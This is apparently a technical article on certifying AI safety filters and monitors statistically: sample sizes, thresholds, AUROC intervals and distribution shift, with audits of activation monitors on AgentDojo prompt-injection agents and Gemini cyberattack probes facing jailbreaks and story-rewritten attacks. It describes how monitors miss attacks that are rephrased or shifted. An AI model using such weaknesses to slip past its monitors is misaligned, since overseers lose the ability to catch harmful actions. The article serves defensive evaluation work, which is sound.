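Suppose a filter's true false-positive rate is α. The chance that it flags none of *n* independent benign cases is (1 − α) to the power of *n*, and the chance is smaller still if the true rate is above α. If *n* is large enough to bring this chance down to δ, a filter with a rate of α or more gets through without a false alarm at most a share δ of the time. Solving for *n* gives

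*n* ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

A test that allows an error or two needs more cases. The table gives the numbers for 95% confidence (δ = 5%).

| Limit on the error rate | No errors | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |

Hallee and Metzroth (2017) list the same 59, 93 and 124 as the first row for use in nuclear engineering, where each case is a run of a reactor simulation. At 90% confidence, 45 error-free cases are enough for a 5% limit (*Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, 2026).

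As a rule of thumb, if a classifier makes no errors in *n* cases, its true error rate is probably below 3/*n*. To certify the 0.05% flag rate that Anthropic reported for its weapons filter, a developer therefore needs about 6,000 benign cases with none flagged.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies this arithmetic to AdvBench, a set of 520 prompts that test whether a model gives harmful replies. If none of the 520 gets a harmful reply, the true rate of harmful replies could still be as high as 0.57%. This result is good evidence about common failures but very poor evidence about rare ones, because a model that fails 0.05% of the time is only 1.3 times as likely to produce it as one that fails 0.1% of the time.

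The formula works for recall too, with harmful cases in place of benign ones and misses in place of false alarms. To certify a recall of 95%, a classifier must catch all of 59 harmful cases, or miss at most one of 93 or two of 124. A good classifier can easily fail these tests. One with a true recall of 97% catches all 59 cases only 17% of the time (0.97^59 ≈ 0.17), so failing that test is weak evidence that a classifier is bad. The same classifier passes the 93-case test 23% of the time and the 124-case test 28% of the time. To give it an 80% chance of passing, the developer needs more than 600 harmful cases.

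A classifier that passes usually has an observed error rate well below the limit. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) studies rules for deciding when to trust an image classifier's answer and warns against confusing the target rate, the upper confidence bound and the rate observed in the final test. With a target of 5% and 1,000 calibration images, one certified rule had an observed error rate of 2.05%.

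*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tests a guardrail on the replies of AI agents and sets its threshold so that at most three of 192 legitimate calibration replies trigger an alert. This keeps the observed false-positive rate below 2%, but with three alerts, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is 4.0%, assuming the replies are independent.

(Computer scientists also use "certificate" for a mathematical proof about how a classifier treats whole regions of possible inputs. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) does this for guardrail classifiers. For one based on the language model BERT, its proofs cover 55% of a modelled distribution of harmful inputs at one threshold and 100% at a more cautious one. Such a proof involves no test sample, but its coverage figure depends on the model of what harmful inputs look like.)

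### Setting a threshold that keeps its budget

If a developer uses the simple budget method and sets the threshold so that ten of 10,000 benign calibration cases score above it, the true false-positive rate will exceed the 0.1% budget about 58% of the time. This happens because the observed rate is only an estimate of the true one.

In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 cases each, with about half the cases benign. They chose thresholds that kept the observed false-positive rate at or below 5%, but the true rate was above 5% in about half of the data sets. Cross-validation, which averages the observed rate over several subsets of the data, did no better.

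Their alternative belongs to Neyman-Pearson classification, which puts a hard limit on one error and then minimises the other. It relies on order statistics, meaning the calibration scores sorted by size. Suppose the developer puts the threshold at the *r*th-highest benign score. The true false-positive rate exceeds α only if fewer than *r* of the *n* calibration cases came from the top share α of all benign scores. Each case has a chance α of coming from there, so

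chance of breaking the limit = P(Binomial(*n*, α) ≤ *r* − 1)

The developer picks the largest *r* that keeps this chance at or below δ. If even *r* = 1 fails, there are too few cases to set any threshold with this guarantee. The minimum number is again log δ / log(1 − α). The method doesn't assume anything about the shape of the score distribution or how the developer trained the classifier. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) points out that the minimum applies only to the held-out benign cases, not to the training data.

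With 10,000 benign cases and a 0.1% budget, *r* is 5, so only four cases may score above the threshold. The stricter threshold lowers recall somewhat, but the loss shrinks as the calibration set grows. The next table shows this for the running example, the classifier with normally distributed scores and an AUROC of 0.95.

| Benign calibration cases | Allowed above the threshold | Typical false-positive rate | Typical recall |
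|---|---|---|---|
| 2,995 | 0 | 0.02% | 12% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 0.05% | 16% |
| 100,000 | 83 | 0.08% | 21% |
| Unlimited | 0.1% of cases | 0.1% | 22% |

The highest of 299 normally distributed values averages 2.874, while the threshold that exactly 1% of all values exceed is 2.326. The running example catches 50% of harmful requests at 2.326 but 29% at 2.874, so meeting only the minimum sample size nearly halves recall here. Hallee and Metzroth's results show the same overshoot at a looser limit. A threshold at the highest score is also unstable. In *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013), 234 of 1,000 repeat samples of 59 values had a higher maximum than the original sample.

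Some published bounds require much more data. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) proposes adding a margin of √(log(2/δ) / (2*m*)) to the intended false-positive rate, where *m* is the number of benign calibration cases. The resulting bound holds for every threshold at once, but reducing the margin to 0.1% at 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) takes about 1.8 million cases. For a filter with one strict threshold, the order-statistic method needs far fewer cases.

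A threshold set on benign cases can stay within its false-positive limit even if the filter misses every attack, so the developer also needs a separate test on harmful cases to certify recall.

### Confidence intervals for AUROC

A set of 100 harmful and 10,000 benign cases contains a million pairs, but an AUROC calculated from them is much less precise than a million independent comparisons would be. Every harmful case appears in 10,000 of the pairs, so one unusual attack affects all of them. The uncertainty depends on how much individual cases differ:

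variance of AUROC ≈ *V*₁ / harmful cases + *V*₀ / benign cases

For each harmful case, we can calculate the share of benign cases that it outscores, and *V*₁ is the variance of those shares. For each benign case, we can calculate the share of harmful cases that outscore it, and *V*₀ is the variance of those shares.

In the running example, *V*₁ and *V*₀ are both about 0.0097. With 100 harmful and 10,000 benign cases, the standard error is 0.0099, which gives a 95% interval from 0.93 to 0.97. Cutting the benign cases to 1,000 barely widens the interval, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 100 harmful cases.

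This narrow AUROC interval leaves about as much doubt about recall as measuring recall directly, and converting it to recall requires an assumption about the shape of the ROC curve. If scores follow the example's equal-spread normal distributions, an AUROC of 0.93 corresponds to a recall of 41% at a false-positive rate of 1%, and an AUROC of 0.97 to a recall of 63%. Measuring recall directly on the same 100 attacks gives an interval of about 40% to 60%.

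Researchers often use the bootstrap instead of a formula to calculate a confidence interval for AUROC. They randomly draw cases from the test set, with replacement, to make a new set of the same size, then recalculate AUROC. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Gao (2026, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*) used 5,000 repetitions to compare two monitors for AI agents. One had an AUROC 0.02 higher than the other, but the interval for the difference ran from −0.01 to 0.06, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The bootstrap fails when the classifier ranks every positive case in the test set above every negative one. Every resample then has an AUROC of 1, so the interval shrinks to a single point, however few cases there are.

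### What the bound takes for granted

The calculations above hold only under certain conditions:

- The cases are independent and come from the population the classifier will meet in use.
- The developer fixes the threshold before the test.
- The developer uses the test set once.
- The labels are correct.
- Each case is the same unit as the one the limit applies to.

**Independence** fails when a test set contains many variations on a few ideas. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* drew its 192 legitimate test replies from 24 request templates and sensibly resampled whole templates to calculate its intervals. If the replies from each template either all triggered alerts or all did not, there would be only 24 independent cases. Even with no alerts, the upper bound on the false-positive rate would be 12%, compared with 1.5% for 192 independent cases. Paraphrasing one attack a hundred times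 similarly inflates the apparent size of a harmful test set.

A company can realistically get a representative sample of benign traffic by drawing recent requests at random, but nobody can draw a random sample of next year's attacks. Besides a large enough sample, Kaur requires that the test inputs represent those in use and that success on them reflect something more general than having learned to pass the test. A certificate for recall is therefore valid for attacks like those in the test, and several kinds of change in use can invalidate it.

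Kaur's framework also applies to campaigns by human attackers. The strength of the evidence from a failed campaign depends on how much more often the attackers break unsafe systems than safe ones. If they would break 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, a single failed campaign multiplies the odds that the system is safe by nine. On a fixed set of prompts, it would take about 4,400 clean results to get equally strong evidence that the harm rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. But if the attackers would break 90% of both kinds of system, a failed campaign provides no evidence. Kaur's rates are illustrative, and a developer would have to estimate the actual rates by testing the same attackers on systems whose weaknesses are known.

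**The threshold** has to come from data not used for certification, as the simulations with the depression questionnaire showed. *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026) reports confidence bounds calculated on the same sample that set its thresholds, but labels them as diagnostics and takes its guarantee from a version that splits the sample in two. The order-statistic method is an exception because its calculation already accounts for using the calibration scores to place the threshold, with *n*, α and δ determining the threshold's rank before anyone looks at the scores.

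**Wrong labels** matter most when the limit on false alarms is very low. A developer might take 2,995 requests from live traffic and assume that all of them are benign. If one request in a thousand is harmful, the sample will contain about three attacks. A filter that catches half of all attacks has a 78% chance of flagging at least one of them. It would then fail a test that allows no alarms, even if it never flagged a benign request.

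Language models now do much of the labelling, and *Noisy but Valid* (2026) examines how to certify a toxicity classifier when a language model judges whether its answers are correct. In one of its safety experiments, some cases have both a trusted label and the judge's verdict, while others have only the verdict. The first group provides an estimate of how often the judge is wrong, which can then be allowed for in the second. Using two judges can hide errors if an error counts only when both agree that the classifier was wrong, because any error that either judge misses is left out of the results.

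The right **unit** is whatever uses up the false-alarm budget. A user of a coding agent cares whether a false alarm interrupts the task, but a monitor may check every step. If each step of a harmless task has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the steps are independent, then

chance of at least one false alarm in *n* steps = 1 − (1 − 0.05)ⁿ

If a classifier wrongly blocks 5% of harmless steps and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful block is 23% for a five-step task, 40% for ten steps and 64% for twenty. To keep that chance at 5% for a ten-step task, the rate per step has to be about 0.5%. Claude Code's monitor blocked 0.4% of ordinary tool calls, so a session of 100 independent calls would have a one-in-three chance of at least one wrongful block.

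Steps of the same task are rarely independent. Gao notes that the task's alarm rate would stay at 5% if all ten steps always triggered alarms together, and would be 50% if no two ever did. Testing more individual steps can't show where a monitor falls in this range, so the developer has to test whole tasks. But repeated checks also give the monitor several chances to catch a harmful task.

### Passing every test and picking the best candidate

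Statisticians usually demand stronger evidence when someone runs several tests, because one of them may succeed by luck. A rule that requires a classifier to pass all its tests needs no such correction. Suppose a classifier must show, each with 95% confidence, a false-positive rate below 1% and a recall above 80%, and its true recall is only 75%. It can be accepted only if it passes the recall test, which happens at most 5% of the time:

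P(passes every test) ≤ P(passes the test it should fail) ≤ δ

A rule that accepts a classifier if it passes either of two tests would need the correction, because a classifier that should fail both could be accepted up to 10% of the time.

Choosing among many candidates also requires a correction. If 20 classifiers each have a true miss rate of exactly 5%, each has about a 5% chance of catching all of 59 harmful cases. If their results were independent, at least one would pass 63% of the time. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of candidates. Each classifier must then catch all of 117 harmful cases if there are 20 candidates, or all of 149 if there are 100. The requirement grows slowly, but a small data set can still have too few cases to meet it. Gogulapati corrected for 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size, so certifying an error rate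 of 5% required at least 171 accepted images with no errors. With 250 calibration images, two of the five scores had no threshold that qualified.

A developer can avoid the correction by choosing the best candidate on the calibration data and testing only that one on fresh cases. But developers often want to keep improving a classifier after a disappointing test. Each revision is another candidate, designed with the previous results in mind. A developer who reads the attacks that a filter missed, changes the filter to catch them and runs the same test again will get a better score even if the filter is no better at catching new attacks.

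*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) covers both situations. The guardrail is an ordinary language model instructed to answer "block" or "allow". It gives no score and so has no threshold to adjust, and the developer can change its strictness only by rewriting the instructions. The first method uses training data to write a fixed set of candidate instructions, then calculates an upper bound on each one's miss rate with the Bonferroni correction. It picks the candidate that lets through the most benign requests among those whose bound is below the limit. If none qualifies, it returns nothing.

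The second method keeps rewriting the instructions after seeing some results, and protects the held-out attacks by restricting what the search can learn from them:

1. It calculates an upper bound on the miss rate from training data. If this is already above the limit, it rejects the candidate without consulting the held-out attacks.
2. Otherwise it calculates the bound on the held-out attacks. If the training bound is the more cautious of the two, the search learns only that the check succeeded.
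3. If the check fails, the search receives a rounded estimate of the miss rate, and the failure uses up part of a fixed allowance.
4. When the allowance runs out, the search stops.

The required confidence level also becomes stricter with each further check and failure, so that the total chance of a wrong certificate stays below δ. Jawad and colleagues report that on four datasets the selected instructions stayed within the permitted miss rate in final tests. With this method, a developer can reuse a test set a limited number of times, but needs a new one after reading the missed attacks to find out what went wrong.

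### An audit of activation monitors

Gao audits activation probes and related monitors in four settings to see which of these conditions they meet, and defines three levels of claim that a result can support. The lowest, representation accessibility, requires a probe to rank held-out cases well, which shows that the model's internal states contain usable information about harm. The next, restricted predictive value, requires the internal states to add something to a competitive method that uses only the information visible at the same moment. The highest, alarm-policy validity, requires a threshold fixed on separate data, enough test cases, a false-alarm rate within budget and sufficient recall. Before calculating the results, Gao set the recall requirement at 80% for false-alarm budgets of both 5% and 10%, but doesn't present it as a universal standard.

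The four settings differ in what the monitor has to predict:

- Models Under Pressure asks whether an input involves high stakes.
- LASR asks whether a small Llama model is about to refuse a request.
- AgentDojo asks whether an agent will carry out a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output. Each case consists of ten attempts at the same task.
- ST-WebAgentBench asks whether an agent using a web browser will fail its task.

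The table gives results for monitors that combine internal states with visible text. False-alarm rates in the final test are in brackets.

| Setting | Benign calibration units | AUROC | Recall at 5% budget | Recall at 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | 69 | 0.96 | 64% (0.7%) | 74% (2.3%) |
| LASR | 372 | 0.93 | 72% (2.4%) | 78% (9.1%) |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 0.80 | 3% (0%) | 58% (20%) |
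| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | 0.87 | No threshold | No threshold |

No monitor reached the highest level. The monitors for Models Under Pressure and LASR reached the second level because, at the 5% budget, they raised recall by 26 and 11 percentage points respectively over the text-based alternatives. The other two stayed at the lowest level.

Gao separates three reasons for failure, each with a different remedy. One is too little data, which was the problem with ST-WebAgentBench. It had 23 benign calibration units, fewer than the 59 needed for a 5% limit or the 29 needed for 10%, so the method set no threshold. The monitor had no false alarms because, without a threshold, it raised no alarms.

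LASR had enough data but poor separation between the two kinds of case. Even without a safety margin for the 5% budget, a monitor based on internal states alone would have caught only 75% of the cases, so more calibration data wouldn't have been enough without a better classifier.

For Models Under Pressure, the shortfall may be partly due to a lack of data. With 69 benign cases, the threshold for the 5% budget had to be the highest benign score, and it produced only 0.7% false alarms in the test. The looser threshold for the 10% budget caught 74% with 2.3% false alarms, still well within the 5% budget. A larger calibration set might therefore have brought the monitor much closer to 80%.

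On AgentDojo, the false-alarm guarantee from calibration did not hold in the test. For the monitor that read the agent's internal state at the end of its input, the 10% threshold had an upper bound of 8.9% on its false-alarm rate. In the test, 14 of 75 cases (18.7%) triggered a false alarm. If both sets had come from the same population, a result that bad would have had a 0.17% probability. The formula was correct, but the test tasks differed from the calibration tasks and evidently produced higher scores.

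Another AgentDojo monitor, which averaged the internal states over the whole input, had an AUROC of 0.92, yet at the 5% threshold it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the malicious instruction. At the 10% threshold it caught four. Some of the gap between AUROC and recall may arise because AUROC compares individual attempts while recall counts whole cases. The test also fell two cases short of the minimum of 40 that Gao had set. But the small sample can't explain the failure at the 5% threshold, because even with only 38 cases, the 95% upper bound on recall is 7.6%.

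Treating ten attempts as one case is a deliberately severe test, because one high-scoring harmless attempt is enough to cause a false alarm. With one attempt per case, the text-based AgentDojo monitor caught 36% of harmful cases at the 5% budget, compared with 5% for ten attempts. That figure comes from only 14 harmful cases, but it suggests that results could be quite different for agents that retry tasks and agents that don't.

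False alarms can also be concentrated in one group of tasks. At the 5% threshold, both false alarms from AgentDojo's text-based monitor came from tasks that used the messaging service Slack. The false-alarm rate was 14% for those tasks and 2.7% overall, so a company whose agents work mainly in Slack couldn't rely on the overall rate. Certifying each group separately would require at least 59 benign cases from each.

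Gao also trained the LASR monitor to maximise partial AUROC over false-positive rates from 0 to 10%. This reduced its full AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% budget its recall rose from 78% to 81% and its false-alarm rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. A developer who chose between the two versions by AUROC would have rejected the one that performed better at this budget. However, Gao tried the change after seeing the test results, so the size of the gain is unreliable, and a version trained for the 5% budget reduced recall from 72% to 57%.

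## Which changes in use leave each measure intact, and which break it?

Gao's AgentDojo monitor exceeded a correctly calculated limit because the test tasks differed from the calibration tasks. A difference like this between the cases a classifier was tested on and those it receives in use is called a distribution shift. It can change prevalence, the scores of harmful cases, the scores of benign cases, or several of these at once, and which changes matter depends on the measure.

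The calculations below use the classifier from the running example (AUROC 0.95), with its threshold fixed at 2.326. At that threshold, it catches 50% of harmful requests and flags 1% of benign ones. Benign scores average 0 and harmful scores average 2.326.

### When harm becomes rarer or more common

Suppose prevalence falls tenfold, to 0.01%, while harmful requests and benign requests each look the same as before. AUROC, J, recall and the false-positive rate don't change, but precision drops from 4.8% to 0.5%. In a million requests, the filter now catches 50 attacks and wrongly flags 9,999 benign requests. If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, net benefit falls from 400 to −50, so the filter is now worse than no filter at this threshold. Any probabilities attached to the scores are also out of date. For a request that scores exactly 2.326, the chance of being harmful falls from 1.5% to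 0.15%.

*A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) proves that sensitivity, specificity and AUROC stay the same when only prevalence changes. Often, other things change too. *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance* (Webb and Ting, 2005) warns against relying on ROC curves if a class contains subclasses that grow at different rates, or if the inputs cause the class.

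Webb and Ting illustrate the second problem with a golfer who plays only when she is free and the weather is pleasant. If she starts playing more often, her free time or the weather must have changed, so the days she stays home will probably look different too. Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, reply that in many problems the class causes the features. An infection causes its symptoms, so an epidemic produces more patients with the same symptoms, and the ROC curve stays the same unless the organism mutates.

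Harmful requests resemble the infection, because the intent comes before the text, but they also resemble mobile-phone fraud, another of Fawcett and Flach's examples, where different kinds of fraudster can multiply at different rates. Suppose a new attack method spreads and adds 1,000 harmful requests per million, with scores that average 1 lower than those of existing attacks. The filter catches 159 of the new requests, so overall recall falls from 50% to 33%. Precision rises from 4.8% to 6.2% because harmful requests are now more common, and a developer who tracked only precision would think the filter had improved.

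### When every score moves

If every score rises by 0.5, the ranking and AUROC stay the same, but the threshold is now too low. The false-positive rate rises from 1% to 3.4% and recall from 50% to 69%. J rises from 0.49 to 0.66, even though the filter wrongly flags about 24,000 more requests per million.

If every score falls by 0.5 instead, the false-positive rate drops to 0.2% and precision rises to 12%. Users would notice fewer refusals and reviewers would find a larger share of the flags correct, but recall would fall to 31%.

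A developer can repair either shift with benign data alone. Moving the threshold by the same 0.5 restores the 1% false-positive rate and the 50% recall. To detect the problem, *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of jailbreak detectors, keeps the threshold fixed, measures the false-positive rate on a second set of benign prompts and compares it with the intended budget. An update to the underlying model can cause this kind of shift even if users' requests stay the same.

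### When only the attacks change

Now suppose harmful scores fall by 1 and benign scores stay the same, perhaps because attackers have learned to phrase their requests more innocently. AUROC drops to 0.83 and recall to 16%. The false-positive rate doesn't change, so monitoring it would not reveal either drop.

The total number of flags is little more help, because it falls by only 3%, from 10,490 to 10,149 per million, and ordinary changes in traffic could easily hide that drop. Resetting the threshold on benign data doesn't help either, because the threshold is already in the right place for the benign scores. The developer needs new harmful examples to detect the loss of recall.

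### When the mix of easy and hard cases changes

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but any given input is as likely to be harmful as before. AUROC can still fall. Suppose the benign traffic in the running example consists of everyday requests until a new product attracts security professionals. Their harmless questions now make up 20% of benign traffic, and their scores average 1.326, much closer to the scores of attacks than everyday requests are. Security questions are as benign as they were before, and the filter still gives each request the same score.

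AUROC is an average over pairs, so we can calculate it separately for the two kinds of benign request and combine the results. A harmful request outscores an everyday one 95% of the time and a security question 76% of the time:

AUROC = 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.76 = 0.91

The false-positive rate is an average of the same kind. It is 1% for everyday requests and 16% for security questions, so the overall rate rises to 4%. Recall stays at 50%.

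Kramár and colleagues' cyberattack probe has a false-positive rate of 6.7% on security questions and 0.7% on other benign traffic. If security questions went from 1% to 20% of benign traffic, the probe's overall false-positive rate would rise from about 0.8% to 1.9%.

A medical simulation by van Amsterdam shows the same effect in a model whose probabilities are correct everywhere. Patients in a screening programme, a general practice and a hospital have different mixes of risk, but a predicted risk of 20% always means a 20% chance of the outcome. With his parameters, AUROC works out at about 0.70 for screening and 0.61 for the hospital, because hospital patients' risks vary less relative to their average. Retraining the model wouldn't raise the lower figure, because it results from the mix of patients.

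He expects this pattern for prognosis, where a patient's characteristics cause a future outcome. For diagnosis, where the disease causes the symptoms, he expects AUROC to stay the same and the predicted probabilities to become wrong. He checked this against 1,170 validation studies of heart-disease models. The variance of relative changes in AUROC was about eight times as high for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones. That fits his theory, but only 16 of the studies were of diagnostic models.

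His analysis also gives a reason to be suspicious of very stable results. If a model's ranking and probabilities are both as accurate at a new site as at the old one, the two sites are probably similar, so the test provides little evidence of how the model handles change.

### When the definition of harm changes

Suppose a company rewrites its policy so that another 500 requests per million, which it used to allow, now count as harmful, and that these score like ordinary benign requests. The filter still flags the same 10,490 requests. Precision stays at 4.8% and the false-positive rate at 1%, but recall falls from 50% to 34% and AUROC from 0.95 to 0.80.

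A monitor that looks only at inputs and scores could not detect this, because neither has changed. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) includes a formal case in which the inputs keep the same distribution and random errors corrupt the labels. A small labelled sample is enough to measure this corruption, because there is only one rate to estimate. A new category of harm is more difficult to measure, because the sample has to include enough cases from that category.

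### Four ways a transferred threshold can fail

Several of these changes can happen at once, as in Patel and Jung's (2026) study of driving data, *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*. Their system finds cars in data from LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Four neural networks process each frame, and the system discards a detection if their estimates of the car's position differ too much. A second version discards it if their confidence that a car is there is too low. The threshold has to keep the share of wrong detections among those accepted, averaged over frames, below a set limit. For a safety filter, a wrong detection corresponds to a harmful case, and the limit applies to the harmful share of what the filter lets through.

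Patel and Jung list four changes that can push a threshold over its limit in a new setting:

1. The scores of correct and wrong detections overlap more.
2. Wrong detections become more common.
3. The scores of both kinds of detection move, so the same threshold accepts a different share of them.
4. Wrong detections spread differently over the frames.

AUROC falls only for the first. The next table gives three cases in which a transferred threshold exceeded a limit of 10%. KITTI and nuScenes are public driving datasets.

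| Threshold moved | AUROC | Share of detections that are wrong | Further change |
|---|---|---|---|
| From near to far cars (KITTI) | 0.915 → 0.845 | 34% → 76% | None reported |
| From clear weather to rain (nuScenes) | 0.844 → 0.856 | 33% → 42% | Different spread over frames |
| From nuScenes to KITTI | 0.749 → 0.905 | 35% → 55% | Scores moved |

In rain, the average share of wrong detections among accepted ones rose from 9% to 17%, although AUROC was slightly higher. In the move between datasets, AUROC rose considerably, but the threshold accepted about 25% of wrong detections on KITTI, compared with 8% on nuScenes. (Each dataset had its own separately trained detector, so this was a transfer of a threshold between two models.)

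Two frames illustrate the effect of spread, one with 19 accepted detections and the other with one. If one of the 20 detections is wrong, the overall error share is 5% whichever frame it is in. The average over frames is 2.6% if the error is in the frame with 19 detections and 50% if it is in the frame with one. A limit on false alarms per user or per session would behave the same way.

A new threshold can correct for scores that have shifted. More overlap between the scores of correct and wrong detections, and more wrong detections, are harder to fix because they reduce the share of correct detections that any threshold can keep within the limit. Transferred thresholds that met a stricter limit of 1% accepted at most 29% of the correct detections, so meeting the limit didn't necessarily make a threshold useful.

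These results treat each frame as independent, but neighbouring frames show the same cars on the same road. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead, only 5 of 240 tests were conclusive, and none showed a broken limit. The study therefore illustrates how AUROC can miss a failure, but it is weak evidence of how often that happens.

### Estimating errors without labels

Since labelling is expensive, developers want to detect these failures from unlabelled traffic. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reports a method that detected a shift in 694 of 800 tests without raising an alarm on a matching unshifted stream. But detecting a shift is much easier than measuring the new error rate. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) gives the best-known argument for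 this.

A developer who knows everything about the old labelled data and has unlimited unlabelled inputs from the new setting still cannot always calculate a classifier's error rate there. If two ways of labelling the new inputs are possible, they disagree about some inputs, and a classifier that follows the first labelling on those inputs makes fewer errors if the first is correct than if the second is. The developer has the same data in both cases, so no calculation can determine which error rate is right. To estimate the error of every possible classifier, the developer must know how likely each new input is to be harmful, which is what the classifier was supposed to predict.

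Garg and colleagues illustrate this with a mixture of two normal distributions, and the running example can be adapted the same way. Suppose unlabelled scores in live traffic look as if 1% of requests, instead of 0.1%, came from the harmful distribution. One explanation is that attacks have become ten times as common. Another is covariate shift, where a request with a given score is as likely to be harmful as before, but more requests have high scores, perhaps because more security professionals are using the product. Both explanations fit the scores perfectly, and in both the filter flags about 14,900 requests per million.

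| Per million requests | Attacks became more common | Covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 10,000 | about 1,700 |
| Caught | 5,000 | about 1,200 |
| Missed | 5,000 | about 500 |
| Recall | 50% | 69% |
| Precision | 34% | 8% |

The number of missed attacks differs by a factor of about ten, and more unlabelled data wouldn't narrow the gap.

Either explanation would allow an estimate if the developer had good reason to believe it. If only prevalence has changed, the two error rates still hold, and the developer can calculate the new prevalence from the share of traffic that the filter flags:

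prevalence = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

The formula gives a prevalence of (1.49% − 1%) / (50% − 1%) = 1%. If covariate shift were the explanation, this estimate would be about six times the actual prevalence.

Under covariate shift, the developer can reweight the old labelled cases to match the new mix of inputs. If security questions made up 1% of the benign test cases but now make up 20% of benign traffic, each one counts 20 times. With 10,000 benign test cases, the new false-positive rate would depend mostly on 100 of them. Reweighting also fails for any kind of request that was absent from the test set. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) develops estimates of recall, the false-positive rate and AUROC under covariate shift, using both labelled and unlabelled data.

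The impossibility result concerns the worst case, and estimating error rates without labels can still work well in practice. Garg and colleagues propose a method called average thresholded confidence. If a classifier is wrong on 10% of labelled cases, the method finds the confidence level that 10% of the labelled cases fall below. If 25% of new cases fall below the same level, it estimates an error rate of 25%. Its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods, but still had large errors when the new data contained unfamiliar subgroups.

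It also estimates overall accuracy, which is of little use when one request in a thousand is harmful. Sensitivity and precision are harder to estimate. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) reports one test on images with synthetic shifts, where the average error in estimating them ranged from 8.5 to 42 percentage points, depending on the method.

*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar impossibility result for the scores within each class, which determine recall and the false-positive rate. Its remedy is to label a sample from the new setting. Halving the uncertainty takes about four times as many labels per class, and examples of a rare class take many labels to find. If 0.1% of requests are attacks, a developer would have to label about 59,000 random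 requests to find the 59 attacks needed to certify a recall of 95%.

Even more cases must be labelled if the shift has moved the classifier close to its acceptance limit. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates the sample needed to certify a precision of 90% in each of 50 groups, with an 80% chance of success per group. Each group needs 450 accepted cases if the true error rate among accepted cases is 5%, but 13,407 if it is 9%.

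### The changes compared

All rows below use the running example with its threshold fixed at 2.326. The last column gives the only figure a developer can get without labels.

| Change | AUROC | J | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | Flags per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.49 | 50% | 1.0% | 4.8% | 10,500 |
| Prevalence falls tenfold | 0.95 | 0.49 | 50% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 10,000 |
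| New attack method doubles prevalence | 0.89 | 0.32 | 33% | 1.0% | 6.2% | 10,600 |
| All scores rise by 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 69% | 3.4% | 2.0% | 34,600 |
| All scores fall by 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 31% | 0.2% | 12% | 2,700 |
| Only harmful scores fall by 1 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 16% | 1.0% | 1.6% | 10,100 |
| Security questions become 20% of benign traffic | 0.91 | 0.46 | 50% | 4.0% | 1.2% | 40,200 |
| Policy adds 500 harmful requests per million | 0.80 | 0.33 | 34% | 1.0% | 4.8% | 10,500 |

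## What has happened when the inputs changed?

The calculations for the running example assume normally distributed scores and change one thing at a time. Four studies from 2026 tested real classifiers on inputs unlike their training data, and in most of the tests several things changed at once.

### Long prompts and the Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues trained most of their cyberattack probes on short prompts and a few conversations. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens (word fragments), and a probe has to process an internal state for each one. Training on long prompts as well cost 22 times as much, so they looked for a design that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

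The final test used four kinds of harmless input and five kinds of attack. Some prompts were very long, typically over 900,000 tokens, and consisted almost entirely of code, with a single request placed before, after or between the files. Other test sets contained conversations that gradually turned malicious, attacks wrapped in known jailbreaks, and attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. The calibration data contained no long prompts, jailbreaks or stories.

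The threshold minimises a weighted average of error rates on the calibration data. The weights are 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. The calibration data contained no harmless security questions, so the weight of 2 did not affect the threshold. It affects only the final test score, which is calculated with the same formula.

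| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Weighted test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean over all tokens | 14% | 99% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Attention probe | 10% | 88% | 0% | 3.5% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9% | 1% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Highest-scoring tokens, 20 heads | 10% | 0% | 82% | 38% |
| Highest-scoring tokens, standard version | 15% | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.4% |
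| Rolling windows (the selected probe) | 9% | 3% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as the classifier | 9% | 6% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

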